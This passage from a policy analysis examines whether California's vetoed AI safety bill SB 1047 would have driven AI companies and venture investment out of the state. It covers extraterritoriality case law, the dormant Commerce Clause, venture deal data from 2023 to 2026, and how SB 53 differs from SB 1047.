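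SB 1047 could have had a much larger effect on the dollars invested than on the number of deals, because the companies that train the biggest models also raise the most money. If those companies accounted for half of the state's AI investment, a 20% cut in their funding would reduce the total by 10% but barely change the number of deals.

GDPR also hurt startups in ways that SB 1047 would not have. It restricted the data that many of them needed for advertising, and small companies could be fined up to €20 million for violations. A startup below SB 1047's thresholds would have kept its usual sources of revenue and would have had no duties as a developer under the bill.

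Two of the explanations for the GDPR results do apply to SB 1047. Companies were unsure what GDPR required, and SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard would have left covered developers with some of the same uncertainty. Many startups also depended on Google, Apple and Facebook, which announced how they would comply only weeks before enforcement began. A startup that builds on another company's AI model is in a similar position, which supports the critics' argument that SB 1047 could have hurt companies it did not regulate. But the European startups also had their own duties under GDPR, and none of the GDPR studies separates the effect of those duties from the effect of depending on a larger company.

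## Whether moving would have avoided the law, and which companies moved

Leaving California helps a company only if the cost of the law stays behind. Under SB 1047 that would have depended on whether the company had a covered model, whether its duties would have ended when it left, and whether it would have saved more than the move cost. As a rough formula:

yearly gain from moving = (chance of being covered × chance that moving ends the duties × yearly compliance cost) − yearly cost of working elsewhere

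Most startups had almost nothing to gain by moving. Suppose a startup has a 2% chance of training a covered model, moving has a 50% chance of ending its duties, and compliance would cost the hypothetical $6 million a year used earlier. Moving would save it an expected $60,000 a year, which is less than two months' pay for an employee earning $400,000 a year.

The few companies that trained models above both thresholds would almost certainly have been covered. Whether they could have avoided the law by moving depended on whether it applied to companies outside California.

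### Whether the duties ended at the state line

Y Combinator's founders wrote that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written". Wiener answered that the bill, like the state's privacy laws, applied to any developer doing business in California. a16z replied that the bill's text did not limit it to developers who did business in California or dealt with Californians. a16z argued that courts would therefore not apply the bill outside the state, and that developers could avoid it by moving.

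a16z was right about the wording. The California Legislature's enrolled text defined a developer as a "person" that trains a covered model, and a person as more or less any individual, company or group. Neither definition mentioned California, and neither did the duties. The only geographical limit was in the definition of critical infrastructure, which meant systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect "in the state".

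Wiener compared SB 1047 to the California Consumer Privacy Act, which expressly covers companies that do business in California. SB 1047 could have used the same phrase but didn't. a16z pointed out the omission on August 2, and the Assembly rewrote much of the bill later that month without fixing it.

Read literally, the bill covered a laboratory in Paris that had never sold anything to a Californian. California courts avoid such results with a presumption against extraterritorial application. They assume the legislature did not intend a statute to govern events outside the state unless the statute clearly states that intent or a court can reasonably infer it from the statute's wording, purpose, subject or history.

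In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court of California considered three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and trained customers for Oracle, a software company headquartered in California. They worked mostly in their home states, but each also spent between 20 and 110 days in California over about three years. The court held that California's overtime law protected them for full days and weeks they worked in the state. It also held that they could not use California's unfair competition law to claim overtime for work elsewhere, even though Oracle had made the decision not to pay it mainly at its California headquarters. The court reasoned that a company breaks the law by failing to pay overtime, not merely by making a wrong decision about it.

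The court looked at where the regulated act took place, and the location of the head office mattered very little. This counts against both Y Combinator's claim about "non-Californian companies" and the view that doing some business in California brings all of a company's conduct under Californian law.

In July 2026, a court of appeal took a similar approach in *Saberin v. Alation*. It refused to apply two California laws on arrest records to a remote employee who lived and worked in another state, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The employer had its headquarters in California, and its agreement with the employee chose California law. But both cases concern employment, and Mayer Brown, a law firm, describes the doctrine as specific to each statute. A court would have had to ask what each duty in SB 1047 regulated and where the regulated activity took place.

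Take a developer that has moved all its staff and computers to Texas but still sells to Californians. The last column is a rough judgment, since no court ever considered the question.

| Duty under SB 1047 | Where the developer would act | Would the duty have survived the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown capability and a written protocol before training | Texas | Doubtful |
| Testing before release | Texas, but for a release that includes California | Arguable |
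| Yearly audit and statement to the attorney general | Texas, about a model that Californians use | Arguable |
| Not releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | California, among other places | Probably |

Wiener's best argument was the bill's purpose. A model trained in Texas could help someone attack a power station in Los Angeles as easily as one trained in San Francisco, so a law meant to prevent such attacks would make little sense if it did not cover out-of-state developers. The bill also required courts to construe it liberally. Wiener's letter supported his reading, although courts tend to give limited weight to one legislator's account of what a bill means.

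xAI trained Grok-3 in Memphis, Tennessee. If a strict territorial reading made the location of the chips decisive, a San Francisco company could, oddly, have avoided the law's pre-training duties by renting computers in another state, without moving any employees. A court might have answered that the company wrote its protocol, or failed to write it, at its California office. The location of the researchers would then matter more than the location of the chips, and moving the headquarters only on paper would not avoid the duties.

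Lawyers and commentators mostly agreed with Wiener. Morgan Lewis told clients in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) that the bill covered any developer offering services in California, wherever its headquarters. It cited no clause for this, and the note mistook California's Government Operations Agency for a federal body, so it is not strong evidence. Pirate Wires' *California’s Controversial AI Bill*, which was hostile to the bill, accepted Wiener's account and called the bill a "long-arm statute". Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) addressed its advice on SB 53, the later law, to companies that do business in California and develop foundation models.

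A developer that moved to Texas but kept its California customers would probably have escaped only some of the duties, and would have had to pay lawyers to determine which ones still applied.

### What the pork case allows states to do

a16z also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not interfere with that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this inferred limit the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading recent case is about pigs.

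In 2018, California voters passed Proposition 12, which banned the in-state sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. They sued, estimating that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2% at the farm, and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

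The farmers' more ambitious argument was that a state may almost never enforce a law that in practice controls business in other states. All nine Justices rejected it, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). The Court was mainly concerned with laws that deliberately favour a state's own businesses over outsiders. Proposition 12 treated Californian farmers the same as everyone else, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that companies selling in a state must normally comply with its laws (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, edited by Barnett and Blackman, 2023).

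Their other argument relied on a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which courts can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Here the Justices split in a complicated way:

- Gorsuch and Thomas thought courts could not weigh farmers' costs against moral and health benefits, and that the farmers had not shown a substantial burden anyway.
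- Barrett agreed that the costs and benefits could not be compared, but thought the burden was substantial.
- Sotomayor and Kagan were willing to keep the balancing test but saw no substantial burden.
- Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson would have let the farmers continue with this part of their case.

a16z told Wiener that a majority had "recently reaffirmed" the balancing test. That is fair, since six Justices wanted to keep it. But the farmers still lost, and a challenger to SB 1047 would have needed to do better than they did.

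In some respects it might have. Proposition 12 regulated what people could sell in California, and a farmer in Iowa who sold no pork there could ignore it. SB 1047 regulated training and, on a literal reading, could have applied to a model that nobody in California used. *Ross* did not approve laws like that. Gorsuch noted that other parts of the Constitution, including due process, still limit how far a state's power extends. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) points out that a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices in 2025 because it controlled sales between companies outside the state.

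On the balancing test, a16z claimed that SB 1047's benefits to California were "essentially nil". A judge would have had trouble agreeing, because the bill aimed to prevent mass casualties and other catastrophes. It might not have worked, but the pork farmers themselves conceded that states may often legislate against health risks they only partly understand. The costs were not obviously worse than the farmers' either. The invented $6 million compliance cost is 6% of a $100 million training run.

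### Whether a16z's two arguments fit together

In a single letter, a16z argued both that SB 1047 placed tremendous burdens on interstate commerce and that it did not regulate developers outside California. These claims are in tension. If the bill applied only within California, most of its burden would have fallen on Californian companies, and the constitutional objection would have been much weaker. But moving to Texas would not have helped companies avoid the bill if it also placed heavy duties on developers there.

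a16z could honestly argue in the alternative, as lawyers often do, that the bill was unconstitutional if it reached outside California and easy to avoid if it did not. But the constitutional argument is an odd basis for predicting relocation, because nobody would have needed to move if a court had struck down the whole law.

The arguments would be consistent if a court had blocked SB 1047 for out-of-state developers and left it in force for Californian ones. The bill allowed for this by saying that if a court held one application of the law invalid, the rest would stand. Under such a ruling, Y Combinator's claim that non-Californian companies would be free of the burden would have been true, and moving would have let a company avoid the law. But a founder who left in 2025 for this reason would have been relying on a lawsuit that might take years, and the court could just as well have upheld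 the entire law.

In 2024 a16z inferred that developers could escape SB 1047 by leaving California, because the bill had no clause limiting it to models developed or used in the state. A year later it drew the opposite conclusion from a similar omission in AB 1018, the California bill on automated decisions. In September 2025 Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer who had signed the letter to Wiener, and Matt Perault objected that without such a clause, a developer in Washington State could face liability under AB 1018 without ever doing business in California.

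Perault and Ramaswamy also argued that small developers have few ways of avoiding state AI laws, because they cannot easily keep their products out of one state, and a company that publishes open-source models cannot control where people use them. That complaint is reasonable, but it undercuts the prediction that such companies would move, because it implies that a developer in Austin would be no safer from California's law than one in San Francisco.

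### What each kind of exit would have achieved

People who talked about companies "leaving" California meant several different things. The table compares these for a company with a covered model, first under Wiener's reading that the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based, and then under a16z's 2024 reading that it did not apply outside California.

| What the company does | Result on Wiener's reading | Result on a16z's 2024 reading |
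|---|---|---|
| Reincorporates in another state and changes nothing else | Still covered | Still covered, because it still works in California |
| Moves its headquarters but leaves its researchers | Still covered | Probably still covered |
| Moves all staff and training but keeps its Californian customers | Still covered | Free of most duties, perhaps not those on releasing a model |
| Withdraws its product from California but stays there | Still covered | Still covered |
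| Moves everything and withdraws its product | Free | Free |

Reincorporating outside California, which Lofgren had warned of, would have been the cheapest step but the least useful. Moving all staff out of the state and giving up customers there would have avoided the law under either reading of it, but any company that needed to recover the cost of a $100 million training run would have been reluctant to do that.

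As evidence that companies might cut off California, a16z pointed to Meta's refusal to release a model in the European Union and Apple's possible delay of some features there. Those decisions made sense because both companies did most of their work outside Europe and could avoid European rules about releasing a product by not releasing it there.

Withdrawing products would have helped Meta and Apple less in California, where they have their headquarters. Blocking Californian users would not have freed them from duties that began before training. Withdrawal could have helped a developer in Paris or Beijing, but those companies were not based in California and so could not have left it. The European cases also support Wiener's point about relocation. Meta and Apple considered holding products back because they could not have avoided the EU's rules by moving.

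### What a company gives up by moving

Economists have measured real gains from working near other people in the same field. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), Enrico Moretti of the University of California, Berkeley, followed about 110,000 inventors through their patents. Inventors who moved to a city with more people in their field then produced more and better patents. He estimates that an inventor in a cluster half the size would produce roughly 5% fewer patents.

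Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline cut the local cluster of inventors by about half. Inventors at other companies in the city became about a fifth less productive, a much bigger drop than his general estimate implies. His study is a better guide than most of what either side offered in 2024, although patents are an imperfect measure of AI research, which companies often keep secret or publish without patenting, and his data ended in 2007.

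Suppose a company with a covered model has 1,000 employees who cost $400,000 each. If moving makes them 5% less productive, the company loses $20 million worth of work a year. It would save $6 million if moving were certain to end its duties under SB 1047, or an expected $3 million if there were a 50% chance. Both savings are smaller than the loss, so the company should stay.

The calculation is different for a company with ten employees and $1 billion in the bank, as Safe Superintelligence had in 2024. Its payroll in this example is only $4 million, and 5% of that is $200,000, far less than the compliance cost. On staff costs alone, a small company with a very large training budget had the strongest reason to move. But if its researchers also get 5% less out of a $140 million training run, it loses another $7 million. Losing even one of its ten employees because they refused to move would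 also be a serious setback.

State policy can still influence where skilled people live. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied scientists with exceptional numbers of patents and found that they moved towards states with lower taxes. Lower business taxes also drew scientists in, so employers mattered as well. Unlike SB 1047, a tax takes money from every high earner and usually ends when they move away.

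### What AI companies did from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a study by Encina Advisors. According to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), the study found that substantial portions of the state's AI-related industries would shut down or leave if SB 1047 passed. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the forecast was never directly tested. But companies could react to the threat of a law before it passed, and according to some reports, they did.

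The best-known case concerned OpenAI. At about the time the company came out against the bill, unnamed sources said that it had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of the uncertain regulation, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*. If the sources were right, a Californian AI company did hold back because of possible regulation, but it only postponed growing in the city and did not move anyone out. The timing suited OpenAI, which was then warning Wiener about lost talent, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported on August 22.

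The pause ended later in 2024, when OpenAI leased roughly 315,000 more square feet in San Francisco's Mission Bay district. Because the veto that September removed the threat of SB 1047, the lease isn't evidence of whether OpenAI would have expanded with the law in force.

OpenAI left its old headquarters in the Mission District that year, but neither reported reason for the move involved SB 1047. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reported that an entity linked to Elon Musk had put the building up for sublease, and that an unnamed source blamed OpenAI's rivalry with Musk's xAI. OpenAI said it had outgrown the building.

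A more serious threat to leave came in September 2025 but had little to do with AI safety law. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan for a more conventional company. About $19 billion in funding depended on the outcome, according to *OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit amid regulatory pressure*. OpenAI denied the Journal's report.

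If executives did discuss leaving, the funding at risk explains why, since it was about 3,000 times the invented $6 million compliance bill. But leaving looked very difficult because OpenAI's researchers were heavily concentrated in San Francisco. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had also helped the city's new mayor prepare for office. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, wrote that OpenAI's investments in San Francisco did not look like those of a company about to leave. It also noted that other AI startups were growing there, including Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October and stayed.

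Newsom signed SB 53 in the same month as the Journal's report, and no AI company appears to have named that law as its reason for leaving California. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state for more regulation after cybersecurity incidents of its own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals find harder to follow, so the request is weak evidence of what startups wanted. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning two years earlier that regulation would drive engineers and entrepreneurs away.

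xAI is the most tempting example for anyone who wants to show that SB 1047's targets left. It was the clearest case of a young startup that the bill would have covered, and it has since merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has its headquarters in Texas. But Musk had announced SpaceX's move from California in July 2024 and blamed a state law about pupils' gender identity. A few weeks later he said that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, according to GZERO Media (2024). A man who was already moving companies to Texas and was happy to say why did not blame the AI bill.

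Nous Research is the only company in this record that named an AI safety law as its reason to move. According to its co-founder, it had begun moving its offices by September 2024 because of SB 1047. Nous was known mainly for fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models. By Epoch AI's estimates, no covered model existed at the time, and fine-tuning an exempt model could not make a company a developer under the bill. Unless Nous planned to train a far larger model, it was moving to avoid duties the bill would not have imposed on it. Critics had feared that alarmed founders would do this, and their own letters had made it more likely.

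### The billionaire tax

Proposition 40, which California voted on in November 2026, is a useful comparison because people could have saved a lot of money by leaving. It proposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who was a California resident on January 1, 2026. Someone with $10 billion would have owed $500 million.

Moving was worthwhile for a billionaire, who knew whether the proposed billionaire tax applied, could escape it by giving up California residency before the deadline, and would have saved far more than the cost of a house in another state. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who gave about $102 million to the campaign against the tax, did move, according to *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026). The residency deadline passed when voters had not yet approved the tax, so people may have good reason to act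 on a proposed law even if it never takes effect.

Newsom took the threat of departures more seriously with a state wealth tax than with SB 1047. He argued that the tax would push rich residents and their businesses out of California, and said he preferred a national one. In 2024 he had said he worried about ceding AI to other states or countries, but when he vetoed SB 1047, he did not predict that companies would leave.

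Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. Opponents had spent $378.4 million on fighting it and on related measures, more than ten times what its supporters raised. Brin moved, but Google kept its headquarters in Mountain View, since the tax would have fallen on its founder's wealth rather than on the company.

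## Venture investment in California after the veto

NVCA warned in September 2024 that mishandling AI regulation would push investment to other tech hubs. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 seventeen days later, and in 2025 California took a much larger share of American venture money than it had in 2023 or 2024. This increase is weak evidence of what the bill would have done, because it never took effect. The months when investors thought it might become law are more informative. The Bay Area's share fell during those months and jumped after the veto, but a few very large deals account for the jump.

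### How to read venture figures

Data firms assign a deal to the place where the startup has its headquarters. The *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), a quarterly report based on figures from the data firm PitchBook, counts companies headquartered in the United States and groups them by metropolitan area. Carta, which keeps ownership records for more than 60,000 startups, also uses the startup's location, not the investor's (Walker, 2026, *US Startup Ecosystem Tiers Bay Area vs Every Other City*). *Is Your State an Early Established or Mature Startup Ecosystem* (Walker, 2026) excludes Delaware because so many startups incorporate there without working there.

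The figures therefore don't show where a startup spends its money. xAI trained Grok-3 in Memphis, but Crunchbase, another data firm, counts the company's funding as Bay Area investment. The figures would also miss some departures. If a San Francisco startup moved half its engineers to Austin but kept its headquarters, its next funding round would still count as Californian.

Deal value is a poor guide to how ordinary startups are doing. According to Stanford and colleagues, half of the money invested in 2025 went into 0.05% of deals, which works out to about eight deals. OpenAI's $40 billion round was almost 12% of the national total. Without it, California's share of deal value in 2025 would have been about 57% instead of 62%.

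NVCA (2026) counted 487 megadeals that year, accounting for 3.2% of deals and 67% of the money invested. The remaining deals totaled about $105 billion, which NVCA compared to an unremarkable year such as 2019. It also estimated that about 30% of AI capital was circular, meaning big cloud companies invested in AI developers that then spent the money on cloud computing.

Deal count is a better measure of startup activity than dollars invested, since a $2 million round counts as much as OpenAI's. Seed funding should help too, but seed rounds now vary more in size, so the number of seed deals is a safer measure than the dollars raised. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in what PitchBook classed as a seed round, and NVCA counted 14 seed or pre-seed deals above $100 million in 2025.

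The definition of an AI company varies between sources. In its report for the second quarter of 2024, PitchBook-NVCA (2024) listed 3,471 American AI deals for 2023, while Stanford and colleagues list 4,421. Estimates of total venture investment also differ. PitchBook put US venture investment in the second quarter of 2024 at $55.6 billion, while EY's *Artificial intelligence boosts Q2 2024 venture capital activity* (2024) put it at $42.9 billion. Comparing one firm's figure for 2023 with another's for 2025 could easily suggest a trend that never happened.

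### The record from 2023 to 2025

NVCA does not seem to have updated its August 2024 figures of more than 850 Californian AI startups and $31 billion raised, so California's share of national investment is the better measure of what happened next. Axios took the state's shares from the PitchBook-NVCA data. The seed figures come from a Crunchbase article that CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, republished as *The Seed Funding Boom Is Concentrating Capital*.

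| Share of US total | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, deal value | 47.2% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 62% |
| California, deal count | 32.5% | 29.1% | 31.7% | 31.5% |
| Bay Area, seed dollars (Crunchbase) | Not given | 28% | 33% | 45% |

California's share of deals rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, even though SB 1047 was pending for almost eight months of that year. The share barely changed in 2025, the first full year after the veto. This doesn't look like investment leaving California while the bill was pending or returning after the veto. Nearly all of the growth in investment in 2025 came from larger deals.

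California's lead was even bigger in AI. Its companies took 80% of AI funding in 2025, the highest share Crunchbase had recorded, according to CryptoRank's *What's Fueling California's Record Run For Startup Funding?* The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*, which also uses Crunchbase data, reports that Bay Area AI companies raised $126 billion, and that 92 of them took $113 billion of it in megadeals.

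NVCA had also predicted that investment would go abroad. In 2023, Californian companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups, according to CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance*. In 2025 the Bay Area alone received 60%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of AI, but only a very large difference could hide a move overseas.

Seed funding is closer to what Y Combinator's founders worried about. The Bay Area's share of seed dollars rose in both years, and its share of seed rounds rose five points in 2025, to about a third. San Francisco startups closed a record 1,404 seed deals in 2025, compared with 666 in New York, according to the Crunchbase count in Latent Space's *SF startups hit a record of 1,404 seed deals in 2025* (2026).

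Large rounds exaggerate the trend in seed funding too. The four biggest metropolitan areas took 72% of seed dollars in 2025. Without rounds of $10 million or more, their share was about 61%, close to the long-run average. The median seed round was smaller in the Bay Area than in New York, Boston or Los Angeles.

Stanford and colleagues report that Los Angeles received 5.2% of US deal value and 6.3% of deals in 2025, both the lowest in a decade, while the Bay Area received a record 52.4% of deal value. Both places have the same state laws and taxes, so something else must explain why their shares diverged. Stanford and colleagues point mainly to AI, since five of the year's ten largest deals went to Bay Area companies. They also mention the return to in-person work and San Francisco's dense community of startups.

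*AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025) reports that investors spread out to cities such as Miami and Phoenix during the pandemic but have since returned to places with plenty of local capital. In early 2025, Bay Area firms held 44% of the money that American venture funds had raised but not yet invested, so a startup that left California would have moved away from that money.

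### Why the boom cannot settle the argument

The boom in California's AI investment after the veto is consistent with both sides' views of SB 1047. Opponents can say that the veto saved this investment, while supporters can say that the bill would have made little difference because it covered so few companies.

California's share of deals also varies too much from year to year to reveal a moderate effect. By NVCA's count, the state had 4,846 of the country's 15,352 deals in 2025, or 31.6%. If SB 1047 had become law and sent 5% of California's deals to other states, the state would have lost 242 deals and its share would have been 30%. That is still higher than in 2023, so the law might have appeared harmless.

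A much larger effect would have been visible. If the number of Californian deals had fallen by 26%, as monthly deals in the EU did relative to the United States after GDPR, the state's share would have dropped to about 25%, even if none of the lost deals had gone elsewhere. SB 1047 was unlikely to have an effect that large.

The figures can test whether the threat of the law frightened investors, as a16z's warning of a "chilling effect" suggested it might. This is only part of the critics' case, since investors might have reacted mainly once companies had to comply, as they did with GDPR.

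### The months when the bill was alive

If the threat of SB 1047 had driven investors away, California's share of deals should have fallen as the bill advanced, been lowest in the third quarter of 2024, when both houses passed it, and recovered after the veto on September 29. Other hubs should have gained while California's share was down. The same pattern should have appeared in small deals and, to some extent, in Los Angeles.

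Neither PitchBook nor Crunchbase seems to have published California's share of AI deals by quarter. The nearest substitute is the Bay Area's share of deals in all sectors, from the PitchBook-NVCA quarterly reports. AI received 60% of the region's venture money in the first quarter of 2024, according to CBRE's *A.I. Fueled Rise in SF Bay Area VC Funding* (2024).

| Quarter | What happened to SB 1047 | Bay Area deals | Share of US deals | Share of US deal value | Same, without the largest deals |
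|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | Introduced February 7 | 570 | About 20% | 39% | Not calculated |
| Q2 2024 | Passed the Senate May 21 | 633 | About 21% | 34% | 31% |
| Q3 2024 | Final passage August 29, veto September 29 | 564 | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Q4 2024 | None | 661 | 23% | 62% | 32% |
| Q1 2025 | None | 658 | 22% | 64% | 30% |

The shares were calculated from the published figures. The national deal counts for the first two quarters are estimates, so the shares of deals for those quarters could be a percentage point too high.

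The Bay Area's share of deal value fell from 39% to 32% while the bill moved through the legislature, then nearly doubled in the first quarter after the veto. At first sight, this pattern supports the critics' argument.

The last column shows why this is misleading. PitchBook-NVCA (2025) attributed 43.2% of US deal value in the fourth quarter of 2024 to five deals, by Databricks, OpenAI, xAI, Waymo and Anthropic. If all five are counted as Bay Area companies, the region's share of the remaining money was 32%, the same as in the quarter before. The calculation leaves out the two largest deals in each of the second and third quarters of 2024, and the five largest in each of the next two quarters. Investors probably began negotiating some of the five fourth-quarter deals before the veto.

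One deal also explains the drop in the spring. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company based in New Jersey, raised $8.6 billion in the second quarter, which increased the national total but not California's. Without that deal, the Bay Area's share would have been about 40%, slightly higher than in the first quarter.

Regional shares of deal value often fluctuate. Dowd (2023), in *Six states where the VC market shifted in Q3*, reported that the western states' share on Carta rose from 44.3% to 53.2% in a single quarter of 2023, months before Wiener introduced the bill. That change was larger than the fall in the Bay Area's share in 2024.

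Deal counts support the critics' case slightly more. The Bay Area had 97 more deals in the fourth quarter of 2024 than in the third, an increase of 17%, while New York had only six more and Boston eight more. If the Bay Area had kept its third-quarter share of deals, it would have had about 84 fewer in the fourth. Investors may have put off some of those 84 deals until Newsom decided.

This is the best evidence in the investment record that the bill held investors back, but deals did not clearly fall before the veto. The Bay Area's share of deals was about the same in the third quarter as in the first, when few people outside Sacramento had heard of SB 1047. Los Angeles had 196 deals in the third quarter and 184 in the fourth, so deals there did not rebound after the veto. The Bay Area figures would look much the same whether investors were completing deals they had delayed because of the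 bill or AI companies there were just having a good quarter.

The most likely destinations did not gain either. Between the first and third quarters of 2024, the number of deals went from 79 to 80 in Austin and from 94 to 73 in Miami, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2024). Texas's share of money raised on Carta had already fallen from 10.19% in early 2023 to 2.32% in early 2024, while California's rose from 37.9% to 59.25%, according to Dowd (2024), *California dominated the VC map in Q1*. Carta's figures for all of 2024, in *California rises, Florida falls*, show that California gained more share than any other state.

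Early-stage deals, the rounds that usually follow seed funding, do not support the critics' account either. It suggests that the share of deals going to the main hubs should have risen after the veto. The Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston together had 56.7% of early-stage deals in the second quarter of 2024, which PitchBook-NVCA found surprisingly high. Their share fell to 55.3% in the third quarter and 52.9% in the fourth. This is a rough measure, because two of the four cities are outside California.

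Investors do not seem to have become nervous about AI everywhere, a change that would have left California's share the same. EY found that AI companies raised 37% of all US venture money in the second quarter of 2024, more than double their share in the first. xAI raised $6 billion of that in May, the month the California Senate passed the bill.

NVCA did not publicly blame the bill for the slow market of 2024. In the report for the third quarter, PitchBook-NVCA (2024) attributed weak dealmaking to high interest rates, inflation and the difficulty of selling startups or listing them on the stock market. The report welcomed the veto in its policy pages but did not mention SB 1047 in its account of dealmaking. Three months later, NVCA still said that the bill would have made early-stage startups pay a fee to fund the Frontier Model Division, which had been removed from the bill before it passed.

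### Safe Superintelligence's $1 billion round

Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, the kind of startup that SB 1047 would have covered. The company, which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, announced the round on September 4, 2024, six days after the legislature passed the bill and 25 days before the veto. The investors were Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel, a16z and NFDG, a partnership run by Nat Friedman and Safe Superintelligence co-founder Daniel Gross.

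a16z had told Wiener a month earlier that developers would likely build their products outside California to avoid the bill. It then put money into a company with a Californian office, a plan to build extremely advanced AI, and enough cash to train a covered model several times over. The round was large enough to make up 20.4% of the money that American startups raised in first-time financings that quarter, according to PitchBook-NVCA.

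This is only one deal. The investors may have agreed to it before the Assembly voted, or expected Newsom to veto the bill. The company could also have moved its research to its office in Israel if the law proved troublesome. Few founders have Ilya Sutskever's reputation, and investors who overlooked the legal risk for him might have been less willing to do so for an unknown founder. However, an unknown founder would rarely have had $100 million to spend on a training run.

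## Venture investment in California under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and California companies then raised more venture money in under eight months than in any previous full year. Investors did not abandon the state under SB 53, but that law is much milder than SB 1047. Two companies also received most of the money, and the measures closest to small startups show a less dramatic change.

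### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final text from September, called this "a very light-touch approach".

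A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it responds when they do. The framework also covers how the developer protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and justify any important change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

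The law lets a developer choose its own safeguards and doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. But a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to promise as little as possible.

Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a short report with each new model that lists details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Most of this would fit on a page, and developers can include it in the technical document they publish with a model anyway.

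Developers of either size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen weights, for example, count only if the theft leads to someone's death or injury. Neither kind of developer may punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must also let those employees report anonymously inside the company.

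Legislators added the revenue test with startups in mind. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of an earlier version of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed a threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. A company like Safe Superintelligence could spend $1 billion on training and still owe only the lighter duties, as long as it had little revenue. xAI can't benefit from this because it now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts too.

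### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing cost | More than 10^26 FLOP at any cost; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Harms in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage |
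| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; attorney general could seek uncapped damages | No duty of reasonable care; penalties for missing or false disclosures and, for large developers, breaking their own framework |
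| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency could revise the FLOP figure | Only the legislature can, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030 and made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature later dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns.

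SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one way because it has no cost test. It covers the $71 million run on B200s that SB 1047 would have exempted in early March 2026. But if the company behind such a run earns less than $500 million a year, its main routine duty is the short report.

The more important difference for most startups concerns open-weight models. SB 53 has no duty of care over modified copies, so we can't tell from what happened in 2026 whether the duty in SB 1047 would have stopped companies from publishing weights.

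### Who still objected

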